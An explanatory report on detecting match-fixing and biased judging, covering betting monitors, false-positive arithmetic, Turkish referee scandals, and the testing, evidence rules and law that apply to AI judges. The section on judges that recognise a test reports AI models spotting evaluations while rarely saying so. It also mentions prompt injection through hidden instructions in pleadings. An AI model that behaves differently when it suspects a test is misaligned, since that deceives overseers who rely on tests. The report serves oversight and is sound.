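A fix does not always move the odds much, because a busy market can absorb a fixer's bets. Monitors therefore also look at the size of bets and the accounts that place them. Sportradar's *Integrity in Action* describes a football match in which the main odds stayed stable while several accounts that rarely bet on corner kicks placed similar, unusually large bets on them within a short time. Sportradar's AI system flagged the bets, and its analysts confirmed that they were suspicious. The pattern suggests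 that the bettors coordinated, but it does not show that a player or referee was involved.

### Sportradar's figures for 2025

Sportradar monitored more than a million events in 70 sports in 2025 and found 1,116 suspicious matches, 1% fewer than in 2024, according to its *Sports Integrity Strengthens as Global Match-Fixing Declines in 2025* (2026). The company's full report puts the rate at one suspicious match in 709, which implies about 790,000 matches, so the two totals must count different things. The rate was one in 326 in football and one in 3,700 in table tennis.

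The number of suspicious matches that Sportradar identified with AI rose by 56%, from 436 to 682. The overall total barely changed, so the number identified without AI fell from 692 to 434. AI may have found new kinds of fixing while older kinds declined, but it may also have flagged matches that other methods would have caught anyway.

The 56% rise also started from a low base. AI helped to detect 977 suspicious matches in 2023, according to Australasian Leisure Management.

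| Year | Suspicious matches | Identified with AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,329 | 977 | 73.5% |
| 2024 | 1,128 | 436 | 38.7% |
| 2025 | 1,116 | 682 | 61.1% |

Sportradar may have changed its definition. Its wording for 2023, "assisted in detecting", could cover more matches than "identified". Either way, the rise is poor evidence that the system became 56% better at finding fixed matches.

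Suspicious cricket matches rose from 16 to 59, which Sportradar attributes to both the growth of short competitions and its improved AI. The company supported 125 sanctions in 2025, but this figure does not measure what share of its suspicions were right, because one match can lead to several sanctions and cases can take years.

### What studies say about accuracy

In 2015 the economist David Forrest and the statistician Ian McHale evaluated Sportradar's system for monitoring European football. Forrest called it "robust" and concluded that activity related to significant fraud was "very likely to be picked up", according to the University of Liverpool's *UEFA match-fixing monitoring system deemed effective*. That conclusion does not include a detection rate or how often the system flags honest matches.

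The study was also not fully independent. Sportradar and UEFA, European football's governing body, asked the two researchers to carry it out, according to the University of Liverpool's *Anti-Match Fixing*. Sportradar had a commercial interest in a good result, and UEFA was already using the system.

Winkelmann, Vienken and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity at Stake*, tested a different method on 1,097 matches from Serie B, Italy's second football division, which has a history of match-fixing. A large European bookmaker gave them the amounts bet on each team during three seasons. For each minute, they modelled:

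log(stake) = effect of public information + market activity + random error

The public information included the score, red cards and each team's chance of winning before the match. In the fitted model, a red card for the opponent more than tripled the expected stakes on a team. Market activity, meaning how busy the betting is at a given moment, can't be observed directly, so the model estimates it from the stakes so far.

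The researchers flagged any minute in which the stakes on a team exceeded the 99.8th percentile predicted by the model. This produced 195 flags in 174 matches. The average flagged stake was about 19 times the overall average.

The flagged teams won only 30 times out of 175, or 17.1%, while the odds implied about 41 wins. If the bettors had known the results, most of the teams they backed should have won. Betting the same amount at every flag would have lost 40% of the money. The match between Lecce and Brescia had four flags, all for bets on Brescia in the first half. It ended 2-2, so those bets lost.

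Winkelmann and colleagues found no evidence of fixing overall. Chance alone could explain the number of flags. People placed bets in roughly 193,000 of the team-minutes in the data, and 0.2% of that is about 390, twice the number flagged. The timing of the flags did fit known cases of fixing, however. The first half contained 55.4% of the flags but only 39.3% of all betting activity, and Sportradar also finds that suspicious live betting on football tends to come early.

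The study cannot show how many fixes the method would catch, because nobody has confirmed a fix in any of these matches. The researchers also tested the model on the same matches they used to build it. They warn that it can miss a sustained increase in betting. If a fixer raises the stakes gradually, the model's prediction rises too, as it would if the market were busier.

### Why most flags can be false

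As with prompt-injection detectors, even an accurate test for fixing produces mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose that 0.1% of contests are fixed, and that a test catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of honest contests. For every 100,000 contests:

| | Contests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100 | 90 |
| Honest | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are real, or about 8%. In general, if *p* is the share of contests that are fixed, *s* the share of fixed contests the test catches and *f* the share of honest contests it flags, then:

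share of flags that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching every fix would raise the share of flags that are real to only 9%, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. Human review is valuable because it can remove false positives. If analysts confirmed 90% of the real flags and wrongly confirmed 5% of the false ones, 81 real cases and about 50 false ones would remain, so 62% would be real. But the test and the analysts together would have missed 19 of the 100 fixes.

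The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common fixing is in the matches being monitored. In a league where 1% of matches are fixed, about 48% of the original test's flags would be correct.

Sportradar called only 0.14% of matches suspicious after review, so its final false positive rate must be far below 1%. But that total isn't enough to determine what share of the suspicious matches were actually fixed. If 0.1% of all matches were fixed and Sportradar caught 90% of them, about 64% of its suspicious matches would be real fixes. If only 0.02% were fixed, the share would be about 13% at the same detection rate.

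### Testing individual judges

To test a judge for favouritism, an investigator needs a benchmark that the judge cannot influence, such as the marks from the rest of the panel. The investigator measures the gap between the judge's mark and the benchmark for every performance, then calculates:

favouritism = average gap for the parties the judge may favour − average gap for everyone else

The subtraction matters because some judges are generous to everybody. If a gymnastics judge marks compatriots 0.16 points above the rest of the panel and other gymnasts 0.06 above, the favouritism is 0.10 points, which is within the range Heiniger and Mercier found in men's gymnastics. The same comparison can show whether a judge marks down a compatriot's closest rivals.

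It is much easier to establish an average bias across many judges than to show that one particular judge is biased. Suppose the gaps for a single judge typically vary by 0.15 points from one routine to the next. After nine routines by compatriots, the average gap has a standard error of 0.15/√9, or 0.05 points. A bonus of 0.10 is then only two standard errors from zero, which is borderline evidence. After 36 routines, the standard error is 0.025 and the same bonus is four standard errors from zero. Tests of this kind would not catch a judge who scored honestly all season and slanted the scores in one final.

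Testing many judges also produces false positives. If a federation tests 300 honest judges and flags any result that an honest judge would produce less than 5% of the time, it should expect to flag about 15 of them. It can reduce this number by retesting those judges on new competitions before accusing anyone.

Another approach is to compare how much people bet when different officials are in charge. Winkelmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found systematically higher betting volumes in matches with certain referees. This approach avoids arguments about whether each decision was right. However, leagues may give their best referees the biggest matches, which attract more bets regardless of the referee, so the comparison has to allow for the teams and the importance of the match.

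Evidence of corruption is stronger when bad decisions and unusual betting occur together. FIFA gave the referee Joseph Lamptey a lifetime ban for making egregious decisions to fix a World Cup qualifier between South Africa and Senegal. According to the University of Liverpool, the case relied on movements in the betting odds. The Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld the ban after McHale testified.

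In the earlier example, a second signal would make the betting flag much more reliable. Suppose that 60% of fixed matches and 2% of honest ones contain a glaring refereeing error, and that in both groups these errors are unrelated to the betting flags. Of the 100 fixed matches, 54 would have both an error and a flag, compared with about 20 of the 99,900 honest ones. About 73% of the matches with both signals would therefore be fixed, up from 8% with the betting flag alone. But an honest mistake can also move the odds, so the unusual betting has to come before the referee's decision.

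### Comparing an AI judge's verdicts with the stakes

Operators could adapt these tests to AI judges. They would first record who stood to gain from each verdict and by how much, including each party's business with the vendor. People who knew neither the verdict nor the stakes would then decide a random sample of the cases again.

Suppose reviewers find 40 wrong verdicts in an arbitration service, of which 30 favour the vendor's regular customers and 10 favour their opponents. If the errors were independent and equally likely to help either side, the regular customers would do this well by chance about once in 900 samples. The reviewers need to count errors rather than wins, because a company that settles its weak cases early should win most of the rest.

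An investigator could check the exam marks an AI judge gives near the pass mark. If 50 is a pass and the AI gives far fewer 49s and far more 50s than blind human markers do, somebody may be helping borderline students. Alternatively, the model may have learned this pattern from human markers who gave such students the benefit of the doubt.

### Swapping names and planting cases

An operator can give an AI judge the same case twice with only the parties' names swapped. This is hard to do with a human judge, who may remember the case. The operator should run each version separately so that the first verdict cannot influence the second.

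Some verdicts will change when a case is repeated with the same names. If swapping the names changes 8% of verdicts but repeating the cases changes 7%, the names probably have little effect. The direction of the changes is more informative. If 80 verdicts change and 60 of them help whichever party has a large company's name, that is strong evidence of favouritism, because random changes should help each side about equally often.

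A swap test can miss bias when other details, such as an address or the style of a contract, still identify the parties. It can also create an absurd case, such as one where a corner shop owns an airline. The operator should replace the identifying details as well, or use invented companies that could plausibly take either role.

Planted cases have known answers. They could be closed disputes with new names, or essays that several experienced markers have scored independently. They should reach the judge the same way as real cases, and someone independent of the operator should choose them and hold the answers. The operator has to remove the results before they affect a school's average or anyone else's place.

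Suppose someone has tampered with a moderation model so that it wrongly clears one in ten fraudulent listings from a certain kind of seller. If the model is otherwise accurate and the operator tests it by planting *n* fraudulent listings from such sellers, the chance that it catches all of them is 0.9ⁿ. With 22 planted listings, the operator has a 90% chance of seeing at least one error. But planted listings from other kinds of sellers would not expose the tampering, and no number of planted cases would expose tampering that affected only one real verdict.

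### Watching for changes after an update

An update can introduce a bias or remove one, so the operator should run the old and new versions on the same closed cases and compare the changed verdicts by who benefits. Comparing only the overall rate of each verdict can miss a bias. If the new version restores 50 posts by one party's supporters and removes 50 by the other's, the removal rate stays the same even though one side gains.

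Live verdicts can reveal problems that do not appear in the old cases. If a platform normally removes 5% of 10,000 posts a day, chance moves that rate by only about 0.2 percentage points on a typical day. A jump to 6% after an update deserves investigation, although the cause could also be a breaking news story that changed what people post.

The Serie B model had difficulty with gradual increases. Similarly, an operator that compares each week only with the week before could miss a bias that grows slowly over a year. The operator should also keep a fixed set of cases and compare every version's results on them with the original results.

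### What does not carry over from sport

When gamblers know about a fix, their bets can expose it, but most grading and arbitration has no betting market to watch. A parent who pays someone to change a child's exam mark is after a university place and leaves no trail of bets. In these cases, investigators have to rely more on complaints, access records and repeated checks of the verdicts.

Prediction market prices can be misleading when an AI judge settles the contract. If the operator has published the model and its instructions, traders can run their own copy to predict the verdict. The price may then move sharply before the official decision without any leak or bribe.

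Another difference is that many verdicts can come from the same model. Monitors can spot a fixed football match because most other matches are honest. But if a model consistently gives low marks to essays in a certain dialect, those marks become part of the normal pattern and don't stand out. Comparing two exam boards will not help if both use the same model. The benchmark has to come from outside the model, such as from blind human marking.

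A shared flaw can also make innocent errors look like deliberate favouritism. In the arbitration example, the 30 errors that helped regular customers might all come from the model misreading one standard clause in their contracts. The one-in-900 calculation would then be wrong, because it treats a single repeated mistake as 30 independent ones. Investigators should group errors by cause before they calculate how unlikely the pattern is.

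Because the same model decides many cases, investigators who learn which clause it misreads can search every past case for that clause and have those cases decided again. Finding one match that a human referee fixed helps them much less in finding the others.

### Judges that recognise a test

Planted cases are less useful if the judge can recognise them and behaves differently when it does. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in earlier tests by the UK institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. An operator therefore cannot assume that a judge has not recognised a test just because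 it does not mention one.

An AI judge may recognise a test without changing its verdict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), discusses Anthropic's search for such changes in Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, evidence from inside the model linked awareness of a test to a specific choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

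These were not tests of AI judges, and an ordinary essay may give a model few clues that someone has planted it. Operators can make planted cases harder to recognize by using real cases that have never been public, since a model may have seen published ones in training. They should also check a random sample of real verdicts, chosen only after the judge has decided them, so that it cannot treat the sampled cases differently.

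## Investigation, sanctions and legal duties

When monitoring or a complaint raises a suspicion, somebody has to find out who was responsible, choose a penalty and decide whether the result stands. Sport has rules and tribunals for this, although they were designed for human officials. Turkish football has applied them to hundreds of people since October 2025.

### The Turkish betting cases

The Turkish Football Federation (TFF) checked 571 referees in its professional leagues and found that 371 had betting accounts and 152 were actively betting, according to SuperSport's *Turkish football suspends 149 referees accused of betting*. Twenty-two of the 152 worked in the top league. One referee had placed 18,227 bets, but none of the 152 appeared to have bet on a match they officiated, as Yücel reported in *Betting scandal involving referees rocks Turkish football* (2025).

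Four days after announcing these figures, the TFF suspended 149 referees for eight to 12 months and kept three cases open (AP, *Turkish soccer federation suspends 149 referees for alleged involvement in betting scandal*, 2025). Sixty-seven appealed, and the TFF's arbitration board rejected every appeal. Idman.Biz's *Turkish Football Federation confirms lifetime bans for 149 referees* (2025) reported that all 149 careers were over, although no suspension was longer than 12 months.

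Zorbay Küçük, the best-known suspect, said someone else had opened a betting account in his name. His was one of the three open cases. The TFF did not penalise him and gave him matches again in November 2026, according to Ajansspor's *İsmi bahis soruşturmasında yer almıştı*. By then he had gone 390 days without refereeing, longer than any of the suspensions (Kalaycı, 2026, *Zorbay Küçük, 390 Gün Sonra Sahaya Döndü*). He returned in the third division, where one of the clubs immediately asked for a disciplinary inquiry into his decisions.

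In October 2026 the TFF provisionally suspended 448 current and former club officials, as Tupikova reported in *Turkish FA Suspends 448 Club Officials for Betting, Trabzonspor's President Among Them* (2026). About two weeks later, its disciplinary board cleared 301 of them for lack of evidence and banned the other 147 for 45 days, according to Calcio News 24's *Scandalo calcioscommesse in Turchia* (2026). A provisional suspension can stop someone from destroying evidence or corrupting another match, but about two-thirds of these officials served one before the board cleared them.

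The appeal body's independence also matters. In *Ali Rıza and Others v. Turkey* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found that the TFF's board of directors had too much power over the federation's arbitration committee, and called for reforms. That ruling came five years before the referees' appeals, so it does not show that those appeals were wrongly decided. In *Altıner Akıncı v. Türkiye*, the same court confirmed that a volleyball referee's dispute over international appointments required an independent tribunal. A sports body that bars an engineer from working on AI judges should expect to offer a similarly independent appeal.

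### The people who appoint the referees

In September 2026 police detained seven senior refereeing officials, including Ferhat Gündoğdu, who chaired the Turkish Football Federation's Central Referee Board. Prosecutors were investigating alleged interference with referees' rankings, scores, match assignments and rules exams (Xinhua, *Türkiye detains top football refereeing officials in corruption probe*, 2026). The authorities had not announced a finding about any particular match (Brown, *Turkish refereeing arrests deepen football governance scrutiny*, 2026).

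A court remanded Gündoğdu and four others in custody, saying the evidence indicated that referees' personal data had unlawfully influenced match appointments (Hürriyet Daily News, *Refereeing chief arrested over alleged data misuse*). Gündoğdu denied wrongdoing. An indictment against another suspect, Ferdi Karadoruk, alleges that board members excluded referees without objective reasons and that people close to a referees' association received exam questions (Anadolu Ajansı, *"Hakemler dosyası" soruşturmasında Ferdi Karadoruk'a 8 yıla kadar hapis istemi*). Karadoruk also denies wrongdoing.

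If the allegations are true, these officials could have influenced matches without contacting a player or making a refereeing decision. The people who choose an AI judge's model, label its training examples and set its acceptance tests have similar power. A rule that covered only the person running the system on match day would not apply to them.

### Who counts as an official

The Council of Europe's match-fixing convention, the Macolin Convention, took effect in 2019. Its definition of an official includes referees, jury members, the staff of competition organisers and "any other accredited persons". This would cover a line-calling technician with a stadium pass, but might not cover an engineer who updates the line-calling software from another country.

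A better test for AI judges is whether a person can change a verdict or learn it before the public does. The right rule then depends on how much access that person has.

| Role | What the person could do | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and operators who can edit the live system | Change a particular verdict | No bets on any contest the system judges |
| Data labellers | Bias many later verdicts slightly | Random allocation of work, two labellers per item, and a duty to declare conflicts |
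| Cloud staff with access to the model or its records | Change or leak a verdict, or delete evidence | The same betting ban as engineers, and a log of every access |
| Other cloud staff | Nothing | No special rule |

A cloud company cannot realistically police the bets of all its employees, but it can restrict access to the AI judge so that the betting ban covers only a few of them. Labellers are harder to cover because they may work for a subcontractor and not know which contests the model will judge.

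Betting bans also vary in scope. FIFA forbids people bound by its ethics code from betting on any football match, while Major League Baseball lets umpires place legal bets on other sports. Banning bets on all football matches makes sense because a referee who never bets on their own matches may still have inside information about a colleague's, or run up debts that a fixer can exploit. The rule should also specify whether holding an account is a breach, since 219 of the Turkish referees had accounts but were not among the 152 active bettors.

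In exams and arbitration, the equivalent of a betting ban would be to bar staff from cases involving their relatives, clients or investments, and from doing paid work for the parties.

### Reporting approaches and handing over records

Officials may have to report an offer even if they refuse it. In *Oriekhov v. UEFA* (2011), the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) upheld a lifetime ban on a Ukrainian referee who had not told European football's governing body that a criminal group had contacted him about a match. A similar rule would require an engineer to report an offer of money to change a pass mark, and a labeller to report a request to favour a particular school.

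An AI vendor's employees need a way to report misconduct outside their own management. More than 30 serving and former referees gave statements to police in the investigation of the Turkish refereeing board, according to Habertürk's *Hakemler müşteki ve tanık olarak ifade verdi* (2026). The referees could hardly have relied on the board to investigate its own chairman. The vendor's employees should likewise be able to go directly to the sport's integrity unit or the exam regulator.

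Sports bodies cannot search homes as the police can, so their rules require officials to cooperate. Tennis investigators can demand phone records, bank statements and devices, and can punish a refusal. The umpire Pat Hoberg and his friend deleted messages, and these powers prevent someone from defeating an investigation that way. An AI vendor would have to write the same duty to cooperate into its contracts with employees and subcontractors. A work phone may also hold trade secrets and private messages, so an independent examiner could search the devices for relevant material.

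A phone search can also help the accused. In the ongoing trial of the Turkish footballer Mert Hakan Yandaş, his lawyer said that an examination of his phone found no log-ins to two betting sites (Anadolu Ajansı, *"Futbolda bahis" davasında Mert Hakan Yandaş ile Ersen Dikmen'in yargılanmasına devam edildi*). In general, though, the absence of log-ins on one phone does not rule out bets on another device or through another person, so investigators also need account and payment records.

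### The standard of proof

In match-fixing cases, the CAS usually asks whether the evidence proves the charge to its "comfortable satisfaction". This standard is higher than the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) but lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. It has no fixed percentage, and the more serious the accusation, the more convincing the evidence has to be. A sport can choose a different standard, and tennis uses the balance of probabilities.

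In a 2016 case about the Albanian football club Skënderbeu, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) accepted betting reports as important evidence but looked for other evidence to support them. A statistical flag that is right 73% of the time would meet the balance of probabilities on its own, but it might not satisfy the CAS and would fall well short of the standard of proof for a criminal conviction.

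It may be much easier to prove that someone tampered with an AI judge than to prove who did it. Suppose the logs make it 95% likely that someone deliberately changed a threshold, but three engineers share the password and no evidence distinguishes them. Each is only about 32% likely to be responsible (95%/3). The organiser should correct the verdict but has no case against any one engineer. Individual logins would help, although they can also mislead, as Küçük's explanation of the betting account illustrates.

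Organisers could correct a verdict on the balance of probabilities but require the higher standard of comfortable satisfaction before punishing anyone. If a sanction could end someone's career, the panel should also see the evidence itself, not just a vendor's summary.

### What evidence to preserve

To check a verdict, investigators need the submission or sensor data, the exact model and instructions, and the raw output. To find the person responsible, they also need:

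- individual access records, including those held by the cloud provider
- each change to the system, with the names of those who requested and approved it
- each labeller's original answers, before anyone merged or corrected them
- relevant messages, payments and betting accounts
- any human reviewer's edits to the verdict

The organiser should send copies of the logs to an independent body as soon as a credible complaint arrives, because the system's operator may be a suspect. The Macolin Convention requires participating states to have legal means of securing electronic evidence, including by preserving it quickly, but those means cannot recover a log the operator has already deleted.

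The EU's AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short. A Turkish investigation of two amateur matches took eight months to reach a decision, so an operator that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted them before the case ended. Operators should keep the logs until the deadline for appeals has passed, and suspend deletion as soon as a dispute begins.

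### When a result is annulled or replayed

Legal experts saw no grounds for annulling results in Turkey's professional leagues after the referee scandal, according to Yücel. The referees had broken the betting rules, but nobody had shown that this changed a match.

The two amateur matches took place at the same time in Kocaeli province to decide a promotion, and players changed how they played according to the score in the other match. The authorities recorded defeats for all four teams, took six points from each and relegated three of them, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Futbol skandalında 8 ay sonra karar* (2026). They also banned 44 players and six coaches and club officials for a combined 462 months, an average of just over nine months each.

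When only the referee is corrupt, a forfeit would punish innocent players. After the CAS upheld Joseph Lamptey's ban for fixing the World Cup qualifier between South Africa and Senegal, FIFA ordered a replay. South Africa had won the original match 2-1. Senegal won the replay 2-0 and qualified for the 2018 World Cup.

Organisers can apply the same distinction to AI judges. A contestant who tampered with the system should forfeit. If someone else did it, the organiser should correct the result if possible and otherwise replay the contest. An exam board, for example, can mark an essay again from the original text. A tennis match would have to be replayed, because an umpire cannot work out how it would have gone after a different call.

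For graded work, the organiser can first check whether the tampering could have changed the winner. Suppose someone altered the marks for a criterion worth 4 points, and the winner finished 6 points ahead. The tampering could have moved the gap between the two contestants by up to 8 points, if it gave the winner full marks and the runner-up none when they deserved the reverse. The organiser should therefore mark both essays again. If the winner had finished 9 points ahead, the result would stand.

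A single replay or re-mark may not be enough if the tampering affected the model itself. The organiser then has to identify every verdict the altered version gave and review those the tampering could have changed. It may also owe compensation to people whose rightful place it can no longer restore.

### Grading and dispute resolution under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating what students have learned and helping judicial authorities interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. The second category also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, which would probably include the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator if the association offered it in the EU. A tool that only sorts case files may fall outside the high-risk rules because it performs a narrow procedural task.

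The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for grading and dispute resolution, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the amendments largely cosmetic and argued that the EU had only given itself more time.

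Once the rules apply, providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical records, build in logging and allow effective human oversight. They will also have to protect these systems against attempts to corrupt their training data or mislead them with manipulated inputs. This duty should cover prompt injection. These duties match many of the safeguards an AI judge needs. But providers of grading and dispute-resolution systems can generally assess their own compliance, so the Act does not guarantee the independent testing needed when there is a conflict of interest.

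The EU's list of high-risk AI systems does not include AI officiating in sport or AI oracles for prediction markets. It does cover systems that evaluate workers or allocate tasks based on their behaviour, so software that scored human referees and assigned their matches could be high-risk, even though software that replaced them would not be. The Digital Services Act sets separate duties for content moderation.

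### Data-protection rights

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows them, the person affected can usually obtain human intervention, state their case and contest the decision. An automated exam mark that leads to a student losing a university place would probably be covered by these rules, since the EU's top court ruled in *Nowak* (2017) that exam answers are personal data.

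Adding a human reviewer at the end does not necessarily avoid the restriction. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, an exam board could be making an automated decision if its staff nearly always accepted the AI's mark.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court ruled that people can ask for an understandable explanation of how a system used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy may have to show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much to disclose. The explanation helps an individual challenge a verdict, but it does not give them access to the model or reveal who else received favourable treatment.

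These rights protect people, not companies, so a construction firm cannot use them to contest an arbitration award. They also do not help a prediction-market trader when the disputed decision concerns the weather. A tennis player could argue that a line call used data about her and cost her prize money, but it is unclear whether a court would treat one call as a significant enough decision.

### Setting aside an arbitral award

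Courts do not normally overturn an arbitration award just because the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong. The US Federal Arbitration Act allows courts to overturn awards on narrow grounds, including fraud, evident partiality, serious procedural misconduct and arbitrators exceeding their powers. A party generally has three months to challenge an award. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that parties cannot add to these grounds by contract, so a clause allowing a court to overturn an award for any AI error would not be enforceable under the Act.

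If a party hid instructions in its pleadings and won, the losing side could argue that the win was obtained by fraud or "undue means". Courts usually ask whether the losing side could have found the fraud earlier with reasonable care. A lawyer who never checked the opponent's files for hidden text might therefore lose this argument, even if the instructions changed the verdict.

If an operator secretly replaced the agreed model, the losing party could ask a court to refuse enforcement of the award. The New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards, allows refusal if the procedure did not follow the parties' agreement. The losing party's objection is stronger if the agreement precisely identifies the model, its instructions and the human arbitrator's role. An agreement that simply permits "AI assistance" may give that party little basis for objecting.

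### Sector rules or existing law

The case against new rules is that contracts can already impose most of the necessary safeguards. A tournament can require its vendor to ban staff from betting, preserve logs, report corrupt approaches and accept audits. It can also adapt these duties to the system, whether it measures a ball's position or scores a dive. Legislators would struggle to write one detailed rule for both, and a small tournament might abandon a useful system if compliance cost too much.

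Existing criminal law covers much of the worst conduct. Britain's Gambling Act 2005 makes it an offence to cheat by interfering with an event that people gamble on, which would cover someone who altered a line-calling system to win a bet. US fraud law can cover similar schemes. Météo-France's criminal complaint over the Paris thermometer also relied on an existing law.

But a contract works only if somebody enforces it. An organiser may prefer to settle privately with its vendor rather than admit that the results were unreliable, and the affected players and bettors may have no right to see the agreement. Criminal law generally requires proof of intent, which prosecutors may lack if nobody had to keep the logs. The Macolin Convention requires states to make companies liable for certain offences that people in leading positions commit for the company's benefit, so it may not cover a vendor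 whose engineer took a bribe for personal gain.

A few sector rules could fill these gaps without prescribing how an AI referee should work. They would require organisers to name the people with access, keep records for a fixed period, report serious failures to an outside body and publish their grounds for annulling a result. Gambling regulators could first apply the rules to competitions on which licensed bookmakers take bets, and ban betting on events that do not comply. Smaller competitions might lose betting income, and some bettors might turn to illegal bookmakers. Regulators should therefore start with events that attract large bets and check whether the benefits justify extending the rules.
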